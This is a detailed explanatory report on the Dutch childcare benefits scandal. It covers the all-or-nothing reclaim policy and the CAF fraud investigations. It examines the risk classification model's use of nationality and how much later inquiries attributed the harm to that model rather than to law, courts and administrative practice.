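# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case of algorithmic discrimination

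## How parents were ruined and why the cabinet resigned, 2005 to January 2021

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax administration wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents between 2005 and 2019 and treated many of them as fraudsters. In the popular account, a discriminatory algorithm picked out families with a migration background, ruined them and brought down the government in January 2021. That account combines two separate questions, and whether it is right depends on both how the administration selected the parents and why its repayment demands were so ruinous.

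The tax administration could demand very large repayments. One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, said she had always had a smile on her face until it sent her a letter telling her to repay €125,000. Van Nispen quoted her when he presented the findings of a later parliamentary inquiry (*Speech Michiel van Nispen*, 2024).

### A benefit paid first and checked later

Childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) has existed since 2005. It covers between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, with the highest share for the poorest families. Parents must pay the rest. The Benefits office (*Toeslagen*), a branch of the Tax and Customs Administration under the Ministry of Finance, paid, checked and reclaimed the benefit, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions.

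The office paid parents in advance, within a legal limit of eight weeks and before it could check their claims, and any reclaim usually came long afterwards, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Politicians deliberately chose this order. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) reconstructs the consequences. It is the report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a committee of lower house members who questioned ministers and officials under oath. Until 2011 the office's computer system was so poor that checks came as much as five years after payment. Even parents who had followed every rule could end up in debt. An official told the committee that an estimate that was off by half an hour a day could lead to a difference of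 €1,200 by the end of the year. The poorest families generally faced the largest reclaims because they received the largest advances.

The 2005 law that governed these payments had no hardship clause, a provision that lets an authority depart from a rule when the result would be unreasonable. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused, arguing that an office with so many payments to make had to process them by routine and that exceptions would disrupt its work. Members of the lower house submitted an amendment to add such a clause but never brought it to a vote.

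The law did not expressly say that parents should lose their whole benefit over a small fault. That practice, the all-or-nothing reclaim, developed in 2009, when the Benefits office was investigating childminding agencies that offered "free" care and charged parents little or no contribution. The office asked the state's lawyer whether it could set these parents' benefit at nil. He advised reducing the benefit instead and assessing each case individually, but called the stricter reading of the law arguable. The office adopted the stricter reading without asking a minister and looked to the courts to confirm it. It later treated paperwork faults, such as a missing signature, the same way.

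In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit covers 90% of that, or €9,000, and the parents owe the remaining €1,000 but can prove that they paid only €900. Under the all-or-nothing reclaim, the missing €100 costs them the full €9,000, which they have already spent on childcare. Marseille, a professor of administrative law, told the committee that the office could instead have cut the benefit in proportion to the missing share of the contribution, here 10%, or €900. If the office had recalculated the benefit from the costs that the parents had paid, the principle it adopted in December 2019, they would have owed about €90. The reclaim was harsher still for the poorest families. A parent on the 96% rate who had paid no contribution owed 24 times the unpaid sum. When a committee member put a figure of up to 25 times to a senior official, he agreed that this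 had been the policy.

### The Bulgarian fraud and the CAF team

The coalition agreement of 2010 had already promised to recover wrongly paid benefits whatever the amount. In the spring of 2013 news broke that a gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registering them at Dutch addresses and opening bank accounts in their names. The gang then claimed benefits, kept most of the money and sent the people home with some cash. The scheme worked because benefits were paid before claims were checked. It involved rent and healthcare benefits, not childcare benefit, but much of the reaction fell on parents who used childcare.

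Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, visited the Benefits office that June and told staff he had had enough. He promised parliament more checks before payment, including checks on applications selected by a statistical risk classification model, and warned that honest applicants might have to wait longer for their money. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new ministerial committee on fraud. The Benefits office received €25 million a year for extra supervision, on condition that it earned the sum back by reducing undue payments. The 2020 parliamentary committee found that the office's managers used this target to guide their decisions until 2019. In late 2018 they moved staff from handling parents' objections to extra supervision to meet the target, and the office postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks.

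On 13 August 2013 a new fraud management team within the tax administration set up the CAF team (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*) to target "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others or made it possible. In childcare, these were agencies. The CAF team investigated agencies and advised the Benefits office, but could not stop benefits itself. Until mid-2016 the office often responded with a "soft stop" for all of an agency's clients, which meant that each parent's benefit would end on a set date unless the parent first proved a right to it. The investigations of childcare agencies almost never led to prosecutions, but they often led the office to stop parents' benefits.

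### CAF 11

The team's eleventh case, code-named Hawaï, concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. It began in 2011 with two alerts about the agency from the municipal health service, which inspects childcare. In late 2013 the CAF team visited sixteen childminders. On 10 April 2014, before anyone had inspected the agency's own records, an enforcement group inside the Benefits office decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. An employee who worked for both that group and the CAF team issued the order on a form that gave little or no reason for it. The team visited Dadim at the end of May. It then consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor, and they concluded that there was no fraud there.

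The office went ahead anyway and stopped the benefit of about 232 families in September 2014, as the Ministerie van Financiën (2017) later wrote to the National Ombudsman in *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"*. Nearly all of them also had to repay what they had received for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The office asked parents for proof but did not tell them which documents were missing or wrong, so they could hardly argue their objections. It left some of those objections untouched for two years.

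Almost all the parents held a second nationality besides Dutch. Staff looked up nationality and dual nationality in CAF cases, and the Data Protection Authority later judged this use of the data discriminatory. But CAF 11 began with signals from health inspectors, not with a risk score. Investigators then pursued the agency, and an employee ordered benefits stopped for everyone on its books. If anything, human suspicion fed into the selection system, since the fraud management team decided in February 2014 to use CAF files to supplement the administration's risk selection.

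At about the same time, the team discussed what officials called the 80/20 approach, which assumed that 80% of a suspect agency's clients were in the wrong and 20% were honest. The director responsible for the CAF team testified that these percentages were assumptions, and the committee found no figures to support them. The head of the tax administration accepted the approach anyway. Managers noted that they should tell their political superiors about the 20%, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, with no record of what they had done about it.

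The checks could hardly correct the presumption. When officials at Social Affairs planned a parallel campaign against childminding agencies, they knew that timesheets were missing in about 80% of cases. An inspector who looked hard enough would therefore find a fault in nearly any case, and under the all-or-nothing reclaim one fault was enough to cancel the right to benefit. According to a presentation officials prepared on another case, De Parel, 87% of the parents had no right to benefit even after their objections. Under such rules, a high failure rate is weak evidence of how many parents had set out to cheat.

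### The label and the courts

The intent or gross negligence label (*opzet/grove schuld*) often turned a large debt into lasting poverty. Normally a parent could ask for a repayment plan that matched the family's means. After two years the tax administration stopped actively collecting whatever remained, though it could still deduct it from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. A parent with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €375 a month for the family in the illustration above. If the parent fell behind, the administration could seize the car or force the sale of the house, and in principle collection had no end date. Agencies that help people in debt could also turn the parent away.

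The administration gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. When the finance ministry examined a sample in 2020, it judged 94% of the labels unjustified by current standards, because staff had recorded the reason badly, had no clear case of intent, or had not properly explained the decision to the parent. Staff often gave the label because a parent had reported the end of childcare late. In a memo of February 2016, officials proposed giving the label without any check to everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, to clear 7,000 requests for a repayment plan. When the committee reported, it was still unknown whether the office had adopted the proposal. The office did use some threshold amount, which requires no statistical model, and any such threshold hit the poorest parents hardest because they had the largest debts.

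When parents went to court, the Council of State repeatedly upheld full reclaims and held that it did not need to test them for proportionality. Its rulings also constrained politicians who had doubts. In December 2012 Weekers wanted to collect only the unpaid contribution from the clients of De Appelbloesem, one of the agencies that had offered free care. Two days after his officials worked out the plan, the Council upheld a full reclaim, and the officials told him that the law left no alternative. His successor, Eric Wiebes, asked in the margin of a 2014 memo why the office took back the whole amount. Civil servants at Social Affairs declined to change the rules, but nobody told Wiebes about their decision.

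The committee's experts differed on how much freedom the Benefits office had. Marseille was convinced that the judges would have accepted a proportional policy if the office had chosen one at the start. Zijlstra, a law professor who analysed the rulings for the committee, thought that they left the office almost no legal room, and that the Council was unlikely to have changed its mind earlier even if the office had asked. Both views must be weighed against the Council's decision on 23 October 2019 to abandon the all-or-nothing reading, although the statutes had not changed. The harshness had come from an interpretation that the office chose and the court then hardened.

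### Exposure and resignation

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the Benefits office had stopped a CAF 11 parent's benefit without due care. Days later Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the office, wrote to its managers that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the CAF 11 parents. The managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see her full memo until December 2020.

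On 9 August 2017 the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play") (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), whose subtitle called the treatment of the 232 families disproportionately harsh. The Ombudsman recommended apologies and compensation. The government treated the case as an isolated one that it had already put right. Weeks after the report, Wiebes told parliament in a written answer that there was no sign of needless damage to parents. When he later testified under oath, he called this answer idiotic.

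The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide public attention in September 2018. Their further questions led the ministry to return to the CAF 11 file, and in June 2019 Menno Snel, by then state secretary, learned how weak the grounds for the investigation had been. He came to favour compensation but waited for advice from a committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner, partly because the government feared the cost of setting a precedent. In November 2019 the Donner committee concluded that the office had treated the CAF 11 parents with institutional bias. In March 2020 it reported that the problems extended well beyond that case to other investigations and the rules themselves.

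The lower house then set up the 2020 parliamentary committee to find out what ministers and top officials had known. It heard witnesses for two weeks in November. On 17 December its chair, van Dam (2020), said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and top officials had had several chances since the benefit began to choose differently and prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The committee found that cabinet and parliament had together passed laws too rigid to do justice to individual cases. It also found that the Ministry of Finance had run the benefit as a mass process and branded parents as deliberate fraudsters, and that the Ministry of Social Affairs had fallen far short in its responsibility for the policy. The administrative courts, it said, had for years helped keep enforcement harsher than the law required. The committee concluded that these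 institutions had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised the government for repeatedly giving parliament late, incomplete and incorrect information.

The committee wrote only about a paragraph on the risk classification model, repeating the Data Protection Authority's finding of discrimination. This brief treatment does not show that the model was harmless, because the lower house had excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality from the committee's mandate, and the Authority had already investigated how the office used nationality to select applications. Still, the committee's explanation of the parents' ruin does not depend on the model. A parent with an incomplete file could lose a year's benefit and be left with no manageable way to repay it, whether a model, an investigator or a routine check had brought the file to a caseworker.

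The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The same day, Rutte sent parliament the government's response to the committee's findings (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021). In a parliamentary debate four days later, one speaker accused the opposition leader Geert Wilders of blaming everything on one man (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021). The speaker said that the committee had not reached that conclusion and that replacing one person or a few would not solve the problem.

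## How the risk model scored applications and used nationality, 2013 to 2020

The risk classification model was one way a parent's file could reach a caseworker. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Benefits office ran it every month on new applications and changes for housing benefit and childcare benefit. The model estimated how likely an application was to contain an error. It did not decide whether a parent was entitled to benefits, and the office did not use it for the final settlement after the end of the year.

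### The monthly run

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, describes the procedure. When a parent applied for benefit or reported a change, the office's payment system produced a draft decision with the total for the year. Once a month, just before turning these drafts into formal decisions and paying out, the office entered them into the model with other data it needed, such as the number of people registered at the parent's address. The model then gave each application a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for the highest risk.

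Most applications scored close to zero, with an average of 0.05 and more than 90% below 0.2. The office sent the highest-scoring applications to manual review, and the cut-off depended on how many applications staff could handle. When few caseworkers were available, only the very highest scores led to a check, so an application that went through in one month might have been held back in another. The office also skipped applications if nothing in them had changed, if it had checked them recently or if it was already handling an objection.

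Official figures for the size of the monthly selection differ. The Data Protection Authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. It also cited the office's statement that it in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021) gives a figure of about 30 a month. The office completed this assessment of the model's privacy risks only after it had stopped using the model. A later count of about 79,000 people selected from 2014 to 2019 is equivalent to more than 1,000 a month for the two benefits together, so the smaller figures cannot describe the whole period.

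The office had other ways of choosing files. It checked childcare claims above a set yearly amount, according to a second letter, dated 8 December (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). It also kept a watch list of people whose every application or change went to a caseworker.

### Training on past cases

The model was a scorecard, a list of indicators with points for each value that together produced the score. The office built it by supervised learning, which derives the points from past examples with known outcomes. Staff first brainstormed possible indicators, drawing on what caseworkers had come across. Analysts then gathered applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect, and software calculated which indicators separated the two groups, at what value and how strongly. In the ministry's illustration, a distance of over 10 kilometres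 between home and childcare would raise the score if errors were more common at that distance. Values typical of correct applications lowered the score. The office never used indicators that had no predictive value.

The indicators changed over time. The official overview *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen* lists the number of people registered at the applicant's address in the childcare model for all six years from 2014 to 2019, and the distance to the childcare address for four of them. Other indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. The parent's own contribution to the childcare costs often weighed heavily, because staff had found more errors where the contribution was small. The poorest parents owed the smallest contributions, so this indicator also picked out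 low incomes.

The indicators also affected one another. Two people registered at one address could be a single parent with a child, or two adults without children. The second situation is unusual for someone claiming childcare benefit, so the model combined the number of residents with the number of children. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote that, because of such links, it could not state how much any one indicator had added to the score over the years.

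Officials called the model "self-learning", meaning that its weights came from examples and could change when it was retrained on new ones. Staff chose the indicators and supplied the cases, and the model did not change between retrainings. Training found correlations between indicators and errors, but the office did not establish beforehand what caused them.

The model's scores therefore depended heavily on its training examples. At first, most of these came from applications that staff had already picked out for checking. When the office built the model in 2013, it also used corrected cases from the predecessor of FSV, its register of fraud signals. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 100 incorrect examples came from foreign applicants because investigators had been looking for Bulgarian gangs, while only 10 of every 100 correct examples did. A model trained on these examples would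 use foreign nationality as a sign of error, even if foreign and Dutch applicants in general made mistakes equally often.

Once the model was running, its scores affected which applications it was later trained on. Results from the reviews it triggered went into its training data, along with results for people on the watch list. Applications with low scores were less likely to be checked, so errors in them were less likely to enter the data.

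The office also reviewed some randomly selected applications. These could show how often people with low scores made mistakes, and whether the groups that the model rated as risky actually made more of them. The ministry's letter gives no number for these applications, so it is unclear how much they offset the ones that were not selected at random.

However, random selection could not correct errors in the caseworkers' decisions. Until October 2019, caseworkers followed the all-or-nothing reading of the law and could fail an application over a document that the office had misplaced. A randomly chosen application that failed for this reason still counted as an example of an incorrect application. The model was therefore predicting which applications would fail a strict review, rather than which were fraudulent.

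### "Dutch nationality: yes or no"

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office added it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud, which came to light while staff were developing the model. Staff had also found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), a record of written questions and answers, the state secretary gave the direct reasons as the Bulgarian fraud and errors by foreign students applying for housing benefit, neither of which concerned childcare. She also acknowledged that how far nationality had helped the office to detect fraud could no longer be established.

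The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The office kept using the indicator for another five years.

The indicator was "yes" for anyone with Dutch nationality, including people with a second nationality, and "no" for everyone else, whichever country they came from. Nearly all the CAF 11 parents were Dutch citizens with a second nationality, so this indicator could not have raised their scores.

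A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter of 21 April, stressed that a "no" could never lead to selection on its own. It could still have decided the outcome for some applicants, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the office has enough staff to check 100 files, and the hundredth-highest score is 0.80. Two single mothers with low incomes submit identical applications for the same childminder. The Dutch mother scores 0.77, and the office pays her as usual. The other mother is Polish, and her "no" for Dutch nationality adds 0.05. She scores 0.82, so the office holds back her application. A well-paid Polish couple whose other indicators add up to 0.04 would score 0.09, and the office would pay them as usual. If the office had more staff and the cut-off fell to 0.75,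 it would check both mothers, and nationality would make no difference. In this example, nationality affects the outcome only for applicants whose other circumstances already put them close to the cut-off.

The nationality indicator's weight fell over the years, which the Ministry of Finance attributed to the growing number of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality in the training data. Retraining could therefore weaken an early bias, though slowly. The state secretary's written answers give both mid-2018 and October 2018 as the date when the office removed the indicator from the childcare model. The indicator appears on the May 2018 scorecard but not on the October one, which fits either date. The office removed it from the housing benefit model after April 2019.

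The model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the personal number that Dutch authorities use to identify people. The stated purpose of this indicator was to determine how long someone had been in the country. An adult who has recently moved to the Netherlands will usually have a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there, which makes the indicator a proxy for nationality. It could also distinguish immigrants who had become Dutch, whom the yes-or-no nationality indicator treated like any other citizen. The ministry first drew attention to the link between number age and nationality in April 2022, when it informed parliament and the Data Protection Authority.

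In November 2019, at the request of the Donner committee, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, when the model no longer used the nationality indicator. People without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented, as were single parents, city dwellers and families with an income below €20,000. Other indicators must therefore have produced the result. The examination covered only one month, although the ministry presumed that other months would look similar. Officials attributed the pattern partly to the fact that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but they could not rule out bias in the model or in the way the office used it.

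### What selection meant for a parent

New applicants selected for review waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment. Selected parents who already received the benefit kept the old amount but did not get the increase they had requested until a caseworker had dealt with the file. The ministry acknowledged that the delay could cause new applicants financial trouble.

The caseworker did not see the score or the reason an application was selected. They checked the application against the legal conditions, such as the parents' working hours, their own contribution and the registration of the childcare provider. Some caseworkers asked for a few documents, while others demanded full proof over a longer period.

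Caseworkers could not see the risk score, so they could not simply defer to it. But they also had no indication of which error to look for and could not tell parents why the office had picked them. They still saw applicants' nationality, which they looked up in the payment system because foreign applicants need a right of residence to qualify for benefit.

The office intended these early checks to prevent large reclaims by catching errors before overpayments built up. The Ministerie van Financiën later conceded that the checks had often caused large reclaims instead. If a parent failed to send a document, or the office failed to record it properly, the caseworker could wrongly reduce the benefit. Because reclaims were all-or-nothing, parents who were more likely to be reviewed were also more likely to face a ruinous decision, even though a person made it.

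### The regulator's findings and the fine

The Data Protection Authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017 that the Benefits office was recording the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. In July 2017, the tax administration told the Authority that it held no such data and did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the Benefits office admitted that this statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

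The Data Protection Authority reported three violations in July 2020. One was that the benefits office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens after January 2014, when the population register stopped recording them. In January 2020 the office's payment system still held this information on 110,000 people, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. The Authority judged this unlawful because Dutch citizens met the nationality condition for the benefit regardless of any second nationality.

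Another violation was the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud. Employees requested applicants' nationality data by hand, without the model, and these searches could include second nationalities. In January 2014, for example, the office followed up a tip about incorrect tax returns filed by 120 to 150 people and linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. It retrieved the details of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Its own analysis found no clear relationship between nationality and abuse.

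The remaining violation was the nationality indicator in the model. Privacy law allowed the office to process personal data where this was necessary for its public task, meaning that no less intrusive method would do. The Authority thought the office could have used a less intrusive method, a single indicator of whether an applicant qualified through Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or another nationality with a valid residence permit. This would have been more informative about whether the applicant was entitled to benefit.

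The Authority then tested for discrimination by asking whether applicants with and without Dutch nationality were comparable, whether the office had distinguished between them, whether this had put one group at a disadvantage, and whether there was an objective justification. Under European human rights case law, unequal treatment based on nationality requires "very weighty reasons", and the office had to prove that it had them. Applicants without Dutch nationality were otherwise comparable to Dutch applicants but were more likely to have their applications reviewed manually. Because a better indicator was possible, the Authority found no justification and judged the processing discriminatory.

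One weakness in this reasoning is that the model predicted errors of every kind, while the proposed alternative concerned only the right to benefits. Staff said they used nationality partly as a sign of whether someone understood the form, which a residence permit does not show. But the burden of proof lay with the office, and the minister accepted the findings.

The Authority identified the disadvantage as a greater chance of being checked. It did not need to show that the indicator led to any particular reclaim, and it did not calculate how many parents lost money because of the indicator. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, a 2023 legal analysis, also cautions that the scandal went well beyond the algorithm and involved the administration's entire working procedure.

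The Authority could establish the use of the indicator only from March 2016, because the office had not documented earlier training. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. The Authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not show that the office had intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin or could have foreseen that effect. It classed the model as profiling, but not as fully automated decision-making, because a caseworker reviewed each selected application.

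On 25 November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). For each violation, the Authority started from the maximum of one penalty category. It raised this to the maximum of the next category for the model and the fraud investigations because the processing was discriminatory. The incorrect statement of 2017 also counted against the office (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 7 December 2021). The state secretary apologised to parents again and did not contest the fine.

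### FSV and SyRI

FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was a register and did not calculate risk scores. When the Benefits office received a signal of possible fraud, an employee decided whether to enter it. Staff also placed about half of the people in FSV on the watch list, and the Ministerie van Financiën could not explain why they chose some people and not others. FSV was not automatically linked to the model, and selection by the model did not normally lead to registration in FSV. The two shared some data through the cases used to build the model in 2013 and the watch-list reviews later used to train it.

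SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) had a different purpose and its own legislation. It let public bodies, including the tax administration, municipalities and benefit agencies, combine their data to look for fraud across several fields. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a separate foundation replaced people's names with codes and compared the combined data with a set of risk indicators. It then restored the identities in suspicious cases and passed those cases to the Ministry of Social Affairs. The government kept the risk models secret, even from parliament.

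Six organisations, including a trade union and several civil rights groups, took the state to court over SyRI. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, because it did not strike a fair balance between that right and the fight against fraud. The judgment did not concern the childcare benefit model, which the Benefits office had stopped running in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. The office's managers shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

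## What later investigations found about the model's share of the harm, 2021 to 2026

### Amnesty's case against the model

In October 2021, nearly two years after the model was last used, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* put it at the centre of the scandal. Amnesty drew on the Data Protection Authority's report, ministerial and parliamentary documents and records of debates. For the harm to parents, it relied on the 2020 parliamentary committee and the press. The report came out a month before the ministry disclosed how the model worked, which probably explains some of its mistakes.

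A "no" on the indicator for Dutch nationality raised the score, and Amnesty International inferred from this that the people behind the model thought some nationalities were more prone to fraud than others. It argued that using nationality this way to look for suspects treats people differently by ethnicity and is therefore racial profiling. The step from nationality to ethnicity is open to dispute, because the indicator gave a German and a Ghanaian the same "no", and the Data Protection Authority had not found enough evidence of racial discrimination.

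Amnesty also called the model a black box. Caseworkers could not see what had produced a score, and parents could not contest a selection they knew nothing about. That criticism remains sound, but Amnesty was wrong to claim that a self-learning algorithm changed its own workings "independently and autonomously". The model changed only when staff retrained it.

Amnesty International demanded compensation for parents whom the model had selected partly because of their nationality. It called for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity data in risk scoring for law enforcement, and for binding human rights assessments of public algorithms. It also wanted the government to stop using black-box systems for high-risk work such as detecting benefit fraud, and to stop using self-learning algorithms for decisions that greatly affect people.

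The report describes the model as "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. The press release, Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, makes a stronger causal claim. It describes racial profiling in the design of the algorithm and then states that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result". Later figures do not support this claim. The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in six years, and most recognised victims were not among the people it selected.

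When the model selected parents who already received benefits, the office kept paying them their old amount during the review. Both texts are therefore only partly right when they also state that the office suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected.

### Who was selected, and by which route

In April 2022 the Ministry of Finance compared the people the model had selected for staff review with everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. Because the two groups differed on many indicators at once, the ministry thought that changing any one indicator would probably not have moved a selected person out of the highest risk group. If so, the nationality indicator decided the outcome for relatively few people. But the ministry inferred this from group averages. It could not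 reconstruct the old scores, so it could not count the applicants whom the nationality indicator had put above the cut-off.

In September 2022, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) published a broader comparison in its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. The institute had received complaints from parents who believed that the Benefits office had discriminated against them. It obtained data on all 527,838 recipients of childcare benefit in 2014 and all 664,036 in 2018, and compared how often the office had picked people of foreign origin and other recipients for a check. It counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, even if they were also Dutch, or had immigrated since 1989. The last column of this table, for 2014, is calculated from the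 institute's percentages.

| Route to a check, 2014 | Dutch origin | Foreign origin | Extra checks per 1,000 parents of foreign origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the final settlement | 10.37% | 16.56% | 62 |
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 24 |
| Rule selecting high benefit amounts | 0.48% | 2.63% | 22 |
| CAF investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | 10 |

The institute reported that the model selected parents of foreign origin 8.39 times as often as other parents. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of selected parents per unselected parent in each group. Because the percentages selected were so small, it is close to the ratio of those percentages, which is about 8. The disparity was largest in CAF investigations, with an odds ratio of 16.10.

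These ratios do not show how many people each route affected. More than half of the extra checks in the table were checks before the final settlement, for which the office did not use the model. The model accounts for about a fifth. By 2018 the gap it produced had shrunk to between seven and eight extra checks per 1,000 parents of foreign origin.

The nationality indicator also cannot explain all of the gap in the model's selection rates. It counted parents with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, but the model still selected 1.43% of them in 2014, compared with 0.43% of all other parents. Other indicators, such as income or the age of the citizen service number, must have contributed.

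The College voor de Rechten van de Mens held that unequal treatment of people of Dutch and foreign origin is a distinction by race, even if it does not affect one ethnic group in particular. This position went further than the Data Protection Authority's and was closer to Amnesty's. The College did not need to prove intent, because the law on indirect discrimination concerns effects. The figures created a presumption of discrimination, which the office then had to rebut in each parent's complaint.

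The cabinet had acknowledged institutional racism in this part of the office's supervision in May 2022. In its reply to the institute that November, however, the Ministerie van Financiën questioned whether the statistics took enough account of the make-up of the benefit population. The objection has some merit. The institute found similar gaps among parents who used the same type of childcare, among both men and women, and among families with the same number of children, but did not compare parents with the same income. The office was more likely to check large claims, so income could explain part of the difference, though the office would still have to justify a method with that effect.

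### Where the scores went

In December 2021 the Ministry of Finance told parliament that the Benefits office did not use the model in CAF investigations. Its letter of April 2022 also corrected this statement, acknowledging that staff had added risk scores to the assessments of a team that screened fraud signals and had a say in whether to open such an investigation. If the scores had often triggered CAF investigations, the model's share of the harm would be much larger than its own selections suggest.

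The office hired PwC to investigate how staff had used the model's risk scores. *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) draws on interviews with 56 employees and more than 2,300 documents. PwC obtained 79 of the screening team's assessments, dating from 2016 to 2019. Of these, 41 included risk scores, covering more than 9,000 people. In three cases the scores helped persuade staff to open an investigation. The scores were also a stated reason for two further investigations. The office carried out at least one of these, in which it examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. In another two cases, staff used a high score as one of several criteria for choosing whom to examine.

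The documents therefore link the scores to at most seven of the 142 cases that the office labelled CAF between 2013 and 2019. The true number could be higher, because nobody recorded one-off requests for scores, PwC did not search employees' individual mailboxes, and the screening assessments date from after CAF 11. On this evidence, though, the model had a minor influence on the CAF investigations.

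Caseworkers doing manual reviews could not see the model's score, but they knew they had received a file because its score was high. Several employees told the consultants that caseworkers might have searched especially carefully for a fault that would confirm the score. If so, the model affected how reviews went as well as who faced them.

From 2014 to 2019 the office used the model to select 92,882 applications. Caseworkers lowered the benefit in 66% of these cases and raised it in 6%. PwC concluded from the reductions that the office had spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment. This is true only if the caseworkers were right, and for most of that time they were applying the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

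### A model built in a long weekend

*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), the Tweede Kamer's 2024 parliamentary inquiry report, describes how the office came to have the model. The office had been planning checks before payment since 2012 and had hired the consultancy Deloitte to help. On 21 April 2013 a television programme exposed the Bulgarian fraud. Four days later, managers decided to speed up the work, and staff developed, tested and introduced the model between 27 and 30 April without writing a functional design.

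The inquiry committee found that nobody had statistically tested the model's indicators before they were used, although the ministry had said that the office never used indicators without predictive value. The committee therefore considered the model's relevance to fighting benefit fraud unclear. In 2016 Deloitte had warned that the office was not retraining the model regularly and that staff did not understand the scores, even as they used them for more purposes.

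The committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked because the ministry could provide training data only for 2014 and 2019, and no results from the monthly runs.

The Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded that the model had made unlawful distinctions between people, but treated it as one of several data systems that violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. The inquiry also attributed the ruin of benefit recipients to badly designed laws, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, courts that offered too little protection, and budget targets that rewarded the search for fraud.

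### Treatment after selection

The Benefits office then tested whether people selected by the model had fared worse than people selected in other ways. It published the results in December 2024 as *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. Caseworkers who had never handled the model's selections went through 2,400 files and recorded what their colleagues had done. Two outside professors reviewed the design and the results.

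The model had selected half of the files, 600 for childcare benefit and 600 for housing benefit. The office compared the childcare files with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit was high, and the housing files with 600 from people whom a caseworker had earlier put on the watch list.

The office found no sign that staff treated parents more harshly after the model selected them. In the childcare files, staff had asked for documents in 448 of the 600 cases selected by the model and in 499 of the 600 comparison cases, which a simple rule had selected for their high benefit amounts. They had telephoned the parent or a third party 96 times in the model's cases and 77 times in the comparison cases. Within a year, they had entered 17 people from the model's cases in FSV, against 24 from the comparison group. The office had chosen 100 files in each group because the parent was a recognised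 victim. Among the remaining 500 in each group, 146 parents selected by the model were recognised victims, against 145 in the comparison group.

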